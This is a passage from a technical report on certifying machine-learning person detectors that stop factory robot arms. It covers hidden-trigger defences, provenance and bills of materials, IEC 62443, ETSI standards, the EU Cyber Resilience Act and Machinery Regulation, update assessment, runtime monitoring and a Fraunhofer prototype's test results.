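Users can sometimes remove a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program calculate 7 + 20 and 5 − 20, then add the two results. A wrong answer stored for 7 + 5 no longer matters. All three steps are right with a probability of 0.85³, or about 61%, so a majority vote over 101 independent attempts would be right about 99% of the time.

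Similar methods provably work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some other simple functions. Nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs that would let someone use the answers for other images to work out whether a given image shows a person.

Other remedies also have gaps. Further training by the buyer may not remove a trigger, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed for the signature construction. Adding random noise to each input helps only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An assessor could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier used them. That would work if the supplier only provided computing power, but the supplier of a detector also chooses the data and the method.

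An integrator should assume that a network from an untrusted source could have a hidden trigger. A laser scanner beside the camera limits the harm, because a pattern that hides a person from the camera doesn't hide them from the scanner. The assessor has to judge the network itself partly from evidence of who made it and how.

### Provenance, signatures and bills of materials

A provenance record lists where each dataset and pretrained model came from, when the supplier obtained it and what the supplier did to it. If researchers discover that somebody poisoned a public image collection in a certain month, the supplier can check whether it downloaded the collection after that. The record doesn't show that the images are sound. The supplier also usually writes the record itself, so an assessor should compare some entries with the original sources.

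The supplier protects the finished file by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The customer recalculates the hash and compares the two. The hash has to arrive by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace a file on a server can also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to the supplier's secret key. The camera should check the signature every time it loads the network, using software that an intruder can't easily change.

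A valid signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but the network in it could contain a hidden trigger. Signatures are still useful for reuse because they let an integrator confirm that the network in its camera is the one the assessor tested. The supplier's test report is relevant to that camera only if the networks are the same.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the programs and libraries in a product. If someone finds a security hole in an image-decoding library, a camera supplier can quickly see which of its products contain the library. A bill of materials for AI adds the trained model, the pretrained model it came from and the datasets. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for this information.

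Many developers don't keep such lists. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models for a core function. Only 21.2% documented these models anywhere outside the code. More than half used several pretrained models, and in half of the projects a pretrained model exchanged information with another model. A list of names and versions would miss those connections. Makers of safety equipment probably keep better records than the average open-source project, but they may download models from the same places.

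A bill of materials also includes only what each supplier knows. If the detector's pretrained model was based on an older model and its publisher never mentioned this, the older model will be missing from the list. Repositories of certified modules could help by requiring a complete record before they accept a model.

### What IEC 62443 covers

Industrial buyers usually ask for security certificates based on IEC 62443, a series of standards for automation and control systems. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops its products. Its eight groups of practices include analysing threats, designing and coding securely, testing, dealing with reported vulnerabilities, and issuing updates. Part 4-2 sets requirements for the product itself, such as identifying users, limiting what they may do, protecting software integrity, and withstanding an overload.

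Part 4-2 grades these capabilities in security levels from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated methods and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against attackers who also have extensive resources. Security levels are separate from safety integrity levels (SILs), which also run from 1 to 4, so a camera with security level 2 isn't necessarily SIL 2 capable.

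Parts 4-1 and 4-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and contain no specific requirements for training data, poisoning or hidden triggers. A supplier can apply the development practices of Part 4-1 to its training process, for example by including poisoned data in its threat analysis, but a certificate doesn't show that it did so. Part 4-2 helps stop an intruder from replacing the model's weights. But a camera with security level 3 could still miss someone wearing a printed pattern, because that person never breaks into the device.

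| Control | What it covers in the model | What it covers in the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Origin of data and pretrained models | Origin of code, if the supplier records it |
| Hash or signature | Whether the file has changed since release | The same |
| Ordinary SBOM | Usually nothing | Programs and libraries |
| Bill of materials for AI | Models and datasets, as far as the supplier knows them | Programs and libraries, if included |
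| IEC 62443-4-1 | Training, only if the supplier chooses to include it | Development, testing and updates |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Protection of the stored file | Access, integrity and availability |

None of these controls measures how the network responds to a manipulated image. An assessor has to test that separately.

### ETSI's standards for AI security

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), also called EN 304 223, fills part of the gap. This version, completed in December 2025, has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life, and applies to systems meant for real use.

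Developers must publish hashes for the model components they pass on. ETSI warns that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so developers must also document how they obtained public training data. The record should include at least the source and date. If developers know of a security threat they can't resolve, they must tell the companies that operate the system.

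The rules require developers and operators to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so a supplier's test results are not enough on their own. A company that chooses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put protective measures in place. The justification might be that no other supplier offered the component.

EN 304 223 is voluntary and sets no pass marks, such as a maximum miss rate under attack. It recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them. A companion specification, TS 104 216, which explains how to assess conformity, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Two suppliers who declare they follow EN 304 223 may therefore have done very different amounts of testing.

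ETSI also has documents on narrower subjects. *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) covers the platform on which AI runs, and older reports cover data supply chains and ways to reduce known threats. KIOS lists eight ETSI documents on AI testing and security from 2024 and 2025. None of them is harmonised, so following them doesn't give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with EU law.

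### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers hardware and software with a data connection, including components that suppliers sell separately, so it applies to a networked person detector. Cars and aircraft have their own rules, so a supplier that sells the same detector to carmakers may need different security evidence for them.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, which Jones Day also describes, isn't binding, but authorities and notified bodies will probably follow it.

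Cameras sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the product rules unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty still applies to them, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but they must report any they learn of.

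The Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in other companies' components and to draw up a bill of materials, two duties quoted in Bauer Group's *Supply Chain Security*. The robot maker therefore has to examine the detector's security, and the detector's supplier has to examine the pretrained model. The Act doesn't define due diligence for model weights. It also doesn't require the bill of materials to list training data, so a supplier could comply without recording where its training images came from.

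It is also unclear when a network's mistake counts as a vulnerability. If people learn that the detector fails to detect a certain vest and exploit this, the supplier plausibly must then report the weakness within 24 hours, even though the code has not changed.

The harmonised standards aren't ready. In summer 2026, 17 ETSI standards for the Act were under public review, according to ERP Today's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. One of them, ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for boot managers* (2026), covers the programs that start a device's software, and could matter for cameras that check signatures at start-up. *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, which sets out general principles, is also a draft. In July the Commission proposed a two-month delay to the standards' 2026 deadlines, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard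 Deadlines Back* (2026). The Act's own dates stay the same, so manufacturers would have less time to apply the finished standards.

### Guidance for operators of plants

Operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives operators of critical infrastructure advice that is not legally binding. The American agency CISA and Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with seven partner agencies and published it on 3 December 2025.

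CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to demand a bill of materials from their suppliers and details of where AI models come from and where they run. Contracts should require the supplier to report signs that the AI gives improper advice or takes inappropriate actions. Operators should also ask whether the product works without a permanent internet connection and whether they can switch off its AI functions. These are good questions for the buyer of a person detector, particularly because the integrator has no automatic legal right to most of the answers.

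The agencies point out that adding AI to a plant always creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Operators should cover these in their safety procedures and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. They should test it away from the live plant first, and set limits at which control returns to conventional automation. For the robot arm, this might mean that a light curtain takes over, with the arm running at reduced speed, when the detector's monitor raises an alarm.

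The agencies want to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. This advice suits software that recommends when to service a generator better than it suits a person detector, which has to stop the arm in a fraction of a second, before anyone could confirm its decision. Engineers have to oversee the detector beforehand, when they set and test the zone, and afterward, when they review alarms and near misses.

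The agencies also note that international AI standards mostly concern office-type computer systems and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial plants. They strongly advise against using large language models for safety decisions.

### Two certified parts, one insecure robot cell

The following example is invented. A factory connects its person detector to a gateway for remote maintenance, and both products have security certificates.

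| Product | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Only devices on the local network can change its settings | Every device on that network is trustworthy |
| Gateway | Only registered technicians can connect, over an encrypted link | The devices behind it check what a technician may change |

Each product works as certified. But a malicious program on a registered technician's laptop can reach the detector once the technician has logged in, and it shortens the protective zone from 1 metre to 0.5 metres. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses 0.5 metres in about 0.31 seconds, while processing a frame and stopping the arm together take 0.4 seconds. The arm is therefore still moving when the person reaches it, even if the network recognises them in the first frame.

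The gateway guarantees that the technician is registered, but the detector assumes that the laptop is trustworthy. Neither assessor knew about the other product, so neither had a reason to notice the difference. To find the fault, somebody has to compare every assumption of each part with what the other parts guarantee. The integrator could then fix it by blocking outside access to the safety settings, or by adding a key switch that someone at the machine has to turn.

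Learned components can also make each other less reliable without any intruder on the computer network. If one model sharpens images before another detects people in them, an assessor who tested the detector on ordinary images knows little about how it responds to sharpened ones. An attacker can disrupt detection by causing errors in the sharpening model alone.

### Combining certificates

Before combining components, a buyer needs to know how thoroughly each was examined and what protection it offers. International Data Spaces' *Component Certification* grades the two separately. The scheme covers connectors, which are programs that companies use to exchange data under agreed rules, and some related components.

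| Level | Assurance level: how someone examined the component | Trust level: what the connector provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-assessment with a checklist, automated interoperability tests | Exchange of data with other members |
| 2 | Outside review of the concept, functional and security tests | All functions for controlling how others use the data |
| 3 | Outside review, tests and an audit of the source code | Additional protection against attacks from inside |

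Applicants choose a combination of trust level and assurance level to suit the intended use, which keeps the cost down for small companies. Some combinations are not allowed. For example, a supplier can't claim protection against internal attacks (trust level 3) on the basis of a self-assessment (assurance level 1).

A similar grid would help buyers of learned components distinguish a detector that resists manipulated images only according to its supplier from one with a more modest claim backed by independent tests. The top assurance level would need different requirements, though, because auditing the source code reveals little about what a network has learned. Assessors would instead have to examine the training data and attack the finished network.

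The grid is used to grade one component at a time and has no rule for combining grades. The lowest grade in a system is a sensible warning but not a safe estimate for the whole system. In the robot cell, the gap between the two products' assumptions would have existed even if both products had received the highest grade.

The EU-funded project CUSTODES (*A Certification approach for dynamic, agile and reUSable assessmenT fOr composite systems*) aims to make security assessments of composite systems reusable. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project has produced a first integrated prototype, a set of templates and categories for reusing certification information, and seven publications. One publication describes a system for inspecting and certifying composite products, and another concerns the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.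 The entry includes no figures for how much assessment work the prototype saves, and no report of any certifier accepting reused evidence because of it.

SECASSURED, a newer project coordinated from Trondheim in Norway, plans to create virtual environments that automatically assess components, including AI components. It also plans tools to help developers combine these components securely. CORDIS's *Building trust into complex systems* describes these aims but gives no results yet.

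Shared templates would make it easier to compare the assumptions of two products. They would have exposed the fault in the robot cell only if both suppliers had stated their assumptions precisely enough. The detector's supplier would have had to write that anyone on the local network can change the zone, and suppliers have a commercial reason to leave such a statement out of a manual.

### When a security patch voids safety evidence

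Even in a well-designed system, security and safety can require opposite actions. Suppose criminals start exploiting a flaw in the program that decodes the detector's camera images. The supplier must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, and it has a patch ready three days later. For security, every factory should install the patch at once.

The safety certificate covers one software version, so it doesn't cover the patched one. The patch leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the decoder now makes additional checks, which increases the time to process a frame from 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. In the one-metre zone, this leaves 0.175 seconds to capture a recognisable image, enough for only three frames instead of four. The supplier's limit of 1 missed person in 10,000 entries doesn't apply when the detector has only three frames.

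Without the patch, an intruder may be able to switch off the detector, but installing it may cause the arm to hit somebody the old version would have detected in time. The factory could disconnect the camera from the wider network until an assessor has examined the patch, provided the detector works offline and nobody can reach it another way. It could also install the patch and enlarge the zone, provided the detector's tests covered the larger distance. An extra 0.05 seconds at 1.6 metres per second requires another 8 centimetres. If neither option is possible, the arm has to stop or run behind a closed fence.

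Suppliers can make the choice easier by preparing for it. A detector certified with 0.05 seconds to spare could have run this patch without dropping a frame. If the supplier signs the network separately from the rest of the software, the assessor can confirm that the weights are the same and focus on timing and whether the new decoder produces identical images. The supplier should compare the images even when a patch looks harmless, since small differences in pixel values can change what a network detects.

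## Updates, monitoring and withdrawal of a certificate

Retraining replaces the network's weights, whereas a security patch may leave them unchanged. A supplier may want to retrain every few months, as customers report people the detector missed. After each retraining, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### What the certificate covers

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a type-examination certificate identifies the approved type, lists any conditions and is valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect compliance with the safety requirements or the conditions of the certificate. If the body approves the modification after any necessary tests, it issues an addition to the original certificate, so an update doesn't always require a completely new assessment.

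For a learned component, the approved type should specify the software version, the weights, the hardware and the ODD.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All miss rates | Hardware failure rates, records of the old training data |
| Compression for another chip | Miss rates, processing time, hardware failure rates | Records of training data and labels |
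| New camera | Miss rates, range, camera failure rates | Training records, tests of unchanged code |
| Changed workplace | Match with the ODD, miss rate at that site | Results for the original ODD |

Compressing a network can change its outputs even though it involves no training. Engineers might round each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one, which leaves only 256 possible values. Most outputs stay the same, but the network may miss a person it only just recognised before.

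A change in the workplace is the easiest kind to overlook. If a factory installs new lamps, the certificate looks as valid as before, and neither the supplier nor the notified body hears about it. Renewal may not reveal the problem either. The notified body renews the certificate without tests if it confirms that neither the product nor the state of the art has changed, and the procedure doesn't require it to check whether customers' factories have changed. But machine learning advances so fast that few detectors are likely to qualify for renewal without tests after five years.

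### A change assessment for new work clothing

Suppose a warehouse gives its staff dark overalls, and the detector starts to miss some workers against the dark floor. The supplier retrains the network with 20,000 additional images of people in these overalls.

The assessment starts with a description of the change. The record should list the added images, the training settings, the software libraries and the hash of the new file, and state that any of the weights may have changed. An entry such as "Now recognises dark overalls" gives only the aim of the change.

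The supplier then goes through the assurance argument to find the claims the change affects. The arm's stopping time and people's walking speed don't depend on the weights, so the integrator's evidence for them still holds. The ODD now includes dark overalls, but because the weights have changed, the old evidence that the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 entries no longer holds for any kind of clothing. Processing time should be the same if the network hasn't grown, but it is easy to measure again.

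Lee and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with the previous one and keeping dated evidence that assessors can trace back to earlier versions. Their pattern includes regression tests, which check whether the new version can still do what earlier versions could. In the invented example below, the new version is worse at detecting people who kneel.

| Group | Old version: misses per 10,000 entries | New version: misses per 10,000 entries | Share of entries, warehouse | Share of entries, workshop |
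|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, usual clothes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Standing, dark overalls | 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Kneeling | 2 | 10 | 2% | 20% |

In the warehouse, the update cuts the detector's overall miss rate from about 2.5 to 0.7 per 10,000 entries, which brings it within the limit. In a workshop where fitters often kneel, the same update raises the miss rate from 0.8 to 2.4. A supplier that tested only on a mix of people like the warehouse's would report a clear improvement and send the workshop a more dangerous detector.

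Measuring such low rates for each group takes many thousands of entries. A quicker check is to play the same recordings through both versions and look at every person the old version found but the new one missed. If most of them are kneeling, the supplier has found the problem long before it can measure it precisely. The final test still needs recordings that the developers haven't used to improve the network.

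For each change, the supplier decides whether the assessor must return. Retraining requires a new assessment because the miss rate may have changed and the notified body has to approve the modification. The body can concentrate on the detection tests without reviewing the hardware evidence again. For a new colour scheme in the settings menu, a written explanation of why it can't affect the safety function should be enough.

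The workshop would be better off with the old version, but the supplier would then have to maintain two versions and prepare security patches for both. Alternatively, the supplier could add images of kneeling people and retrain again, but that would restart the assessment.

A factory that retrains the detector on its own images takes on the manufacturer's duties if the retraining counts as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. An unforeseen change counts if it adds risk that requires either new guards or protective devices whose installation involves changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If the retrained detector missed more people and the factory had to wire a light curtain into the safety control system to compensate, the retraining would probably meet this definition.

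### Safety performance indicators

Tests before an update can't cover everything that happens afterwards. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement taken during operation to check one claim in the assurance argument. If it crosses a set threshold, the claim is in doubt. The concept comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products.

In Locherer and colleagues' example, if the detector misses a person in five successive frames, the SPI signals that a claim no longer holds. The developers then look for the root cause, which may lead to an update.

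The threshold of five is only an example, and the right number depends on the machine. In the one-metre zone described earlier, the detector has about four frames to recognise a person, so a threshold of five would be reached too late. A threshold of two or three would give some warning in time to stop the arm.

A claim that a detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 entries allows for an occasional miss. With ten entries an hour around the clock, a detector exactly at that limit has about a 15% chance of missing at least one person in a given week, but only about a 1% chance of missing two or more. One miss should start an investigation, and a second in the same week is good evidence that the claim is false.

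An ordinary performance figure, such as "found 99% of people in June", measures how well the detector did, while a safety performance indicator (SPI) shows whether a particular safety claim still holds. A monitor that stops the machine has to halt the arm within a fraction of a second if the image goes dark, whereas an SPI may lead to a meeting the next morning. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges monitors by how much safety they add and how much they reduce the component's availability, since every unnecessary stop loses working time. If a monitor stops the arm whenever the lens is dirty, the number of such stops per week could also serve as an SPI for the claim that the factory keeps the lens clean.

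SPIs can also check assumptions about the site. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes this use for automated vehicles. In a factory, a light meter could check that brightness stays within the stated range, and a laser scanner could measure how fast people walk. These are leading indicators, which give a warning before anybody is hurt. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, are easier to interpret but come too late to prevent the first injury.

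The biggest difficulty is finding out that the detector has missed somebody. Software can spot the gap when the detector loses a person for four frames and then detects them again a step further on. A person who is never detected leaves no gap, so the factory needs a second sensor, or people who check a sample of recordings, to find these misses.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) used a simulator to test a detector for traffic cones at road works. The position of every object in the simulator is known, so the detector's misses could be counted. Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. During the drives, a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method updated the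 confidence in the claim about the detector's performance.

If the method only added new results to old ones, it would react too slowly. Missing the next ten cones would lower the recall only from 95.66% to 95.27%. Herd and Heinemann therefore subtract an extra penalty for violations, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly over later frames without violations. A short night-time drive produced too little evidence for a conclusion either way.

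This makes a sensible alarm, but the resulting figure no longer estimates how often the detector fails, so an integrator shouldn't use it in a SIL calculation. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, which they rarely are. Herd and Heinemann expect the thresholds to need a lot of tuning in real use. They suggest that auditors may prefer periodic summaries, with a record of how the company handled each violation, to a live stream of signals.

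### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a component processes live data, but nothing acts on its outputs. The supplier could run the retrained detector beside the certified one in the warehouse, while only the certified version can stop the arm. People then review the moments when their outputs differ. Herd and Heinemann suggest using their method in this phase too, to decide which data to collect and when to retrain.

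Shadow data includes real workers, lamps and dirt, so no one has to think of these conditions in advance. At ten entries an hour, one factory needs about 18 weeks to record 30,000 entries, while 30 factories need less than five days. The slower route may be more informative for that factory because it includes a change of season. An integrator can also run a detector in shadow operation at a new site before relying on it. A light curtain protects people for the first few months while evidence about the detector builds up at that site.

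If both versions miss the same person, they don't disagree and nobody reviews the moment, so a reference sensor is useful here too. Shadow operation also can't show how people will react to the new version. If it stopped the arm needlessly twenty times a day, workers might look for ways to switch it off. The new version should run on its own processor, because on a shared one it could slow down the certified version, which has only 0.1 seconds to process a frame.

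### One component, many customers

If the detector's miss rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 entries, a single factory would take months to notice. Across 300 factories with ten entries an hour each, misses would rise from about 50 to 100 a week, and the supplier would know within days if someone counted the misses and reported them to the supplier.

The factory normally holds the images, which show its workers and perhaps its trade secrets. The integrator knows the stopping distance and the layout of the zone, and only the supplier can interpret the network's behaviour. Locherer and colleagues note that monitoring a component throughout its life also burdens its customers, and that the infrastructure needed for monitoring may be impossible to set up or unwelcome. As a practical compromise, the factory can keep the video and send the supplier only counts for each condition and short clips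 of failures with faces obscured. The supplier should then check that the detector still fails on the altered clips, because obscuring a face changes the image.

Suppose one factory finds that the detector misses people wearing a certain rain jacket. The supplier first reproduces the failure and works out which versions it affects and under what conditions. Without waiting for a complete repair, it should then warn every integrator and recommend a temporary measure, such as banning the jacket near the arm or running the arm more slowly.

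The Machinery Regulation supports part of this process. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately, and must inform the national authorities if it presents a risk. Manufacturers, importers and distributors must also be able to tell the authorities, for at least ten years, which other companies in the supply chain they supplied. This duty doesn't extend to the factories that use the machines, so a supplier may know every robot maker that bought its detector without knowing where the robots are. The sales contract should require the robot maker to keep a list of sites and pass on warnings.

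### Projects on continuous certification

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, separates four activities that the term "continuous assurance" tends to blur together: reviews at fixed dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges, and reassessment after particular events. For the detector, the factory could review the certificate every year, measure the light all day, send a dummy in unusual clothing into the zone every month, and call the supplier when it buys new workwear. The framework's intervals are illustrations, and its benefits are still a hypothesis.

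*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, found studies that link the software for training and running models to certification. When monitoring shows that conditions have changed, the system updates the assurance evidence and starts a new safety evaluation. One automotive example, SMIRK, combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

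The best-funded attempt to change certification itself is the EU project CERTIFAI, which had an EU grant of about €3.9 million and ran from September 2023 to August 2026 under the Spanish research centre Tecnalia. *CertifAI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes the same project, with the same full name and grant. Despite its name, the project is mainly about using AI to help certify the cyber security of digital products. CORDIS's *AI-powered ICT certification* describes its aim as replacing an expensive one-time assessment with partial, continuous recertification.

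DNV lists five trials, in settings such as maritime drones, railways, wildfire sensing and smart grids. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the work up to February 2025, describes a combined database of security requirements, software that drafts security arguments, automated searches for vulnerabilities and a first release of the whole framework. It gives no figures for the time or money saved. The deliverables CORDIS has published are initial versions, so the project has produced tools but hasn't yet shown publicly that they let certifiers renew certificates faster.

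Even a good result would only partly apply to a person detector, because a program can check a bill of materials for newly published software flaws, but there is no comparable list of the people a detector misses. DNV also points out that using AI tools for its own audits would mean AI monitoring AI, which it thinks needs more research.

Other projects have similar aims. ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps* describes a method that assesses machine-learning models from development records and operating data, and CORDIS's *Advanced solutions for Continuous Cloud Certification-as-a-service* describes a method for cloud services. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing the static certificate with a continuous signal of trustworthiness. Its method turns evidence from many tools into passes and failures, and its example is an office assistant, Microsoft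 365 Copilot. A factory can do this for light levels and software versions, but to check whether a system misses people, it first needs a sensor that detects the people missed.

### Approving changes in advance

If every retraining has to wait for an assessor, a detector with a known fault may stay in use for months. The supplier and assessor could instead agree beforehand on which changes the supplier may make and which tests each new version must pass.

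The AI Act allows something like this for systems that keep learning after sale. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes such a plan as an envelope that defines the permitted updates and the expected shifts in performance. Unplanned changes require a new assessment if they affect compliance. But it is hard to decide when a change meets that condition, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for research on a workable threshold and on periodic reassessment as an alternative to full recertification.

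Suppliers of machinery components can't rely on this exemption, because the article that contains it isn't among the AI Act provisions that must be reintroduced through the Machinery Regulation, as listed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The Machinery Regulation excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification, but it separately requires relevant changes to an approved type to be examined, even if they were planned. A notified body might attach an update plan to a certificate as a condition, but the regulation doesn't explicitly provide for this.

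For the detector, a plan could allow the supplier to add images of new clothing while keeping the same camera, processor and network structure. The plan would set a maximum miss rate for each group, including kneeling people, and require a period of shadow operation and a way to return to the old version.

One objection is that the assessor then certifies only the retraining process, so nobody independent has examined the network that protects the workers. Even a careful process can produce a bad network. Small losses can also compound. If the plan lets each update raise the miss rate for kneeling people by 10%, ten updates can raise it to about 2.6 times the original. The plan should therefore require each version to be compared with both the previous version and the one the assessor originally examined.

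European law already allows certification of a process in some cases, such as full quality assurance. But an approved quality system is weaker evidence about a retrained network than about a steel guard, because an inspector can also check the guard directly by measuring it.

An assessor can answer much of the objection by keeping a secret set of recordings and testing every new version on it before release, which might take hours instead of months. The set becomes less effective over time because the supplier learns a little about its contents from each pass or failure, so the assessor has to keep adding new recordings.

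With such a test, it is reasonable to approve a change in advance if the recordings would reveal any harmful effects, as they would for retraining on new clothing. Advance approval isn't reasonable for a new camera or outdoor use, because the recordings were made in indoor halls with the old camera. Without an independent test of each version, the objection is strong enough to reject the arrangement for a component that people's safety depends on.

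### Suspension and withdrawal

If a review shows that a type-examination certificate is no longer valid, the notified body must withdraw it, and the manufacturer must stop selling the product. Withdrawing the certificate does not by itself stop the use of detectors already in operation. The manufacturer must still correct or recall any that are unsafe, and the authorities can require action throughout the EU. If the manufacturer doesn't act, the authorities must ensure that the product is restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and must inform the public.

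The notified body must report a withdrawal to the authority that supervises it and to other notified bodies, so that the supplier can't take a rejected detector to one of them without its knowing. The regulation doesn't require the notified body to tell the factories that use the detector. An integrator's contract should therefore require the supplier to report any restriction, suspension or withdrawal immediately.

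*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a public record that anyone can check. A certifier could suspend or revoke an authorisation if a serious incident occurred, evidence turned out to be wrong, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed their limits. Operators, insurers and authorities would all see the same status at the same time.

It would be safer for the notice to name the affected versions and conditions than for each camera to check this record and stop the arm when the certificate lapses. Each factory could then decide whether to close the fence, run the arm slowly or rely on another sensor. With automatic stops, one mistaken entry, or an attacker who could alter the record, might halt 300 factories at once, and some machines can't stop safely at an arbitrary moment. If the certifier suspends the certificate because the detector misses kneeling people,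 the workshop has to act before its next shift, but a factory where nobody can kneel near the arm has time to plan a replacement.

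## Assessments in factories

Few learned components that protect people in factories have a revocable certificate. The most detailed public account of developing such a component is about a prototype person detector, which Kurzidem and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS described in April 2026.

### A robot arm that ignores vehicles

The detector monitors an indoor production hall where trained staff walk freely, sometimes carrying toolboxes. Driverless vehicles bring goods, and robot arms work at fixed positions. An arm has to stop for people but not for vehicles, because the project doesn't count a collision between an arm and a vehicle as a safety hazard. A light curtain would stop the arm for both, so the network is useful only if it can tell people from vehicles. The study doesn't cover the vehicles' own devices for stopping in front of people.

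Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that divides the area into three zones. The arm runs at full speed if a person is in the first zone, slows down if someone enters the second and stops if someone enters the third.

A risk assessment under two machine safety standards, ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, produced the top safety requirement: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." The team split this into smaller goals, some for mechanical parts such as guards and some for the software. The goal for the network is a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people within the ODD. The team defined this as performance level (PL) b, the second-lowest level, which requires fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor has PL d, which requires fewer than 1 in a million hours.

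The ODD has three groups of entries. The first covers the environment, including dust, light and temperature. The second covers things that move, and the third covers the background, shadows and anything that blocks the view. Every entry has the same form, as in this example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking: 1,600 mm/s; arms and legs: 2,000 mm/s; acceleration: 2,000 mm/s² |
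| Assumption | The limits apply to everyone the safety function protects |

An integrator can compare an entry like this with its own site. Kurzidem and colleagues expect the ODD to grow during development, because tests may show that the network reacts to a condition nobody had listed.

The team collected its data in a laboratory that imitates a production hall, with the arm in the middle. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera by an object may be visible to another. The team looked for scenes that are difficult for detection programs, recorded more examples of situations that were too rare in the data, and labelled the people and vehicles itself.

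The team used common, publicly available object detection networks for the model. It added a conventional motion detection program as a fallback for people the network doesn't recognise.

### One person in four missed

The test set had 2,520 frames, in which the team had marked 7,532 people. The network missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The team had deliberately included difficult cases, such as partly hidden and fully covered people, so the network would probably miss fewer people in an ordinary hall. But the study doesn't break down the misses by condition, so an integrator can't estimate the rate for the conditions in its own hall.

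Kurzidem and colleagues then considered combining several frames. If the frames are independent and the network misses a person in each with a probability of 0.2518, it misses the person in n successive frames with a probability of 0.2518ⁿ. This is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight frames and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine. They conclude that nine independent frames would satisfy the requirement, since the result is below 10⁻⁵.

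This compares different units, because 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one group of nine frames and PL b limits failures per hour. If ten people an hour approach the arm, and each gives the network one group of nine frames, the failure rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the limit. Groups of eleven frames would bring the rate within the limit. At 20 frames per second, nine frames take 0.45 seconds, so the one-metre zone from the earlier examples would have to grow to about 1.4 metres, which many halls can accommodate.

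The assumption that errors in different frames are independent is a much bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation holds only if the network has no systematic errors, but they found three kinds. Someone who bends down to tie a shoe for five seconds appears in 100 nearly identical frames, and a network that misses the first will probably miss most of the others. Suppose the network can never recognise 1 person in 1,000 because of their pose or clothing. The system then misses at least 1 in 1,000 people however many frames it combines, about 250 times as many as the calculation suggests. The nine-frame calculation is therefore not evidence that the detector meets PL b.

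### Failures and remedies

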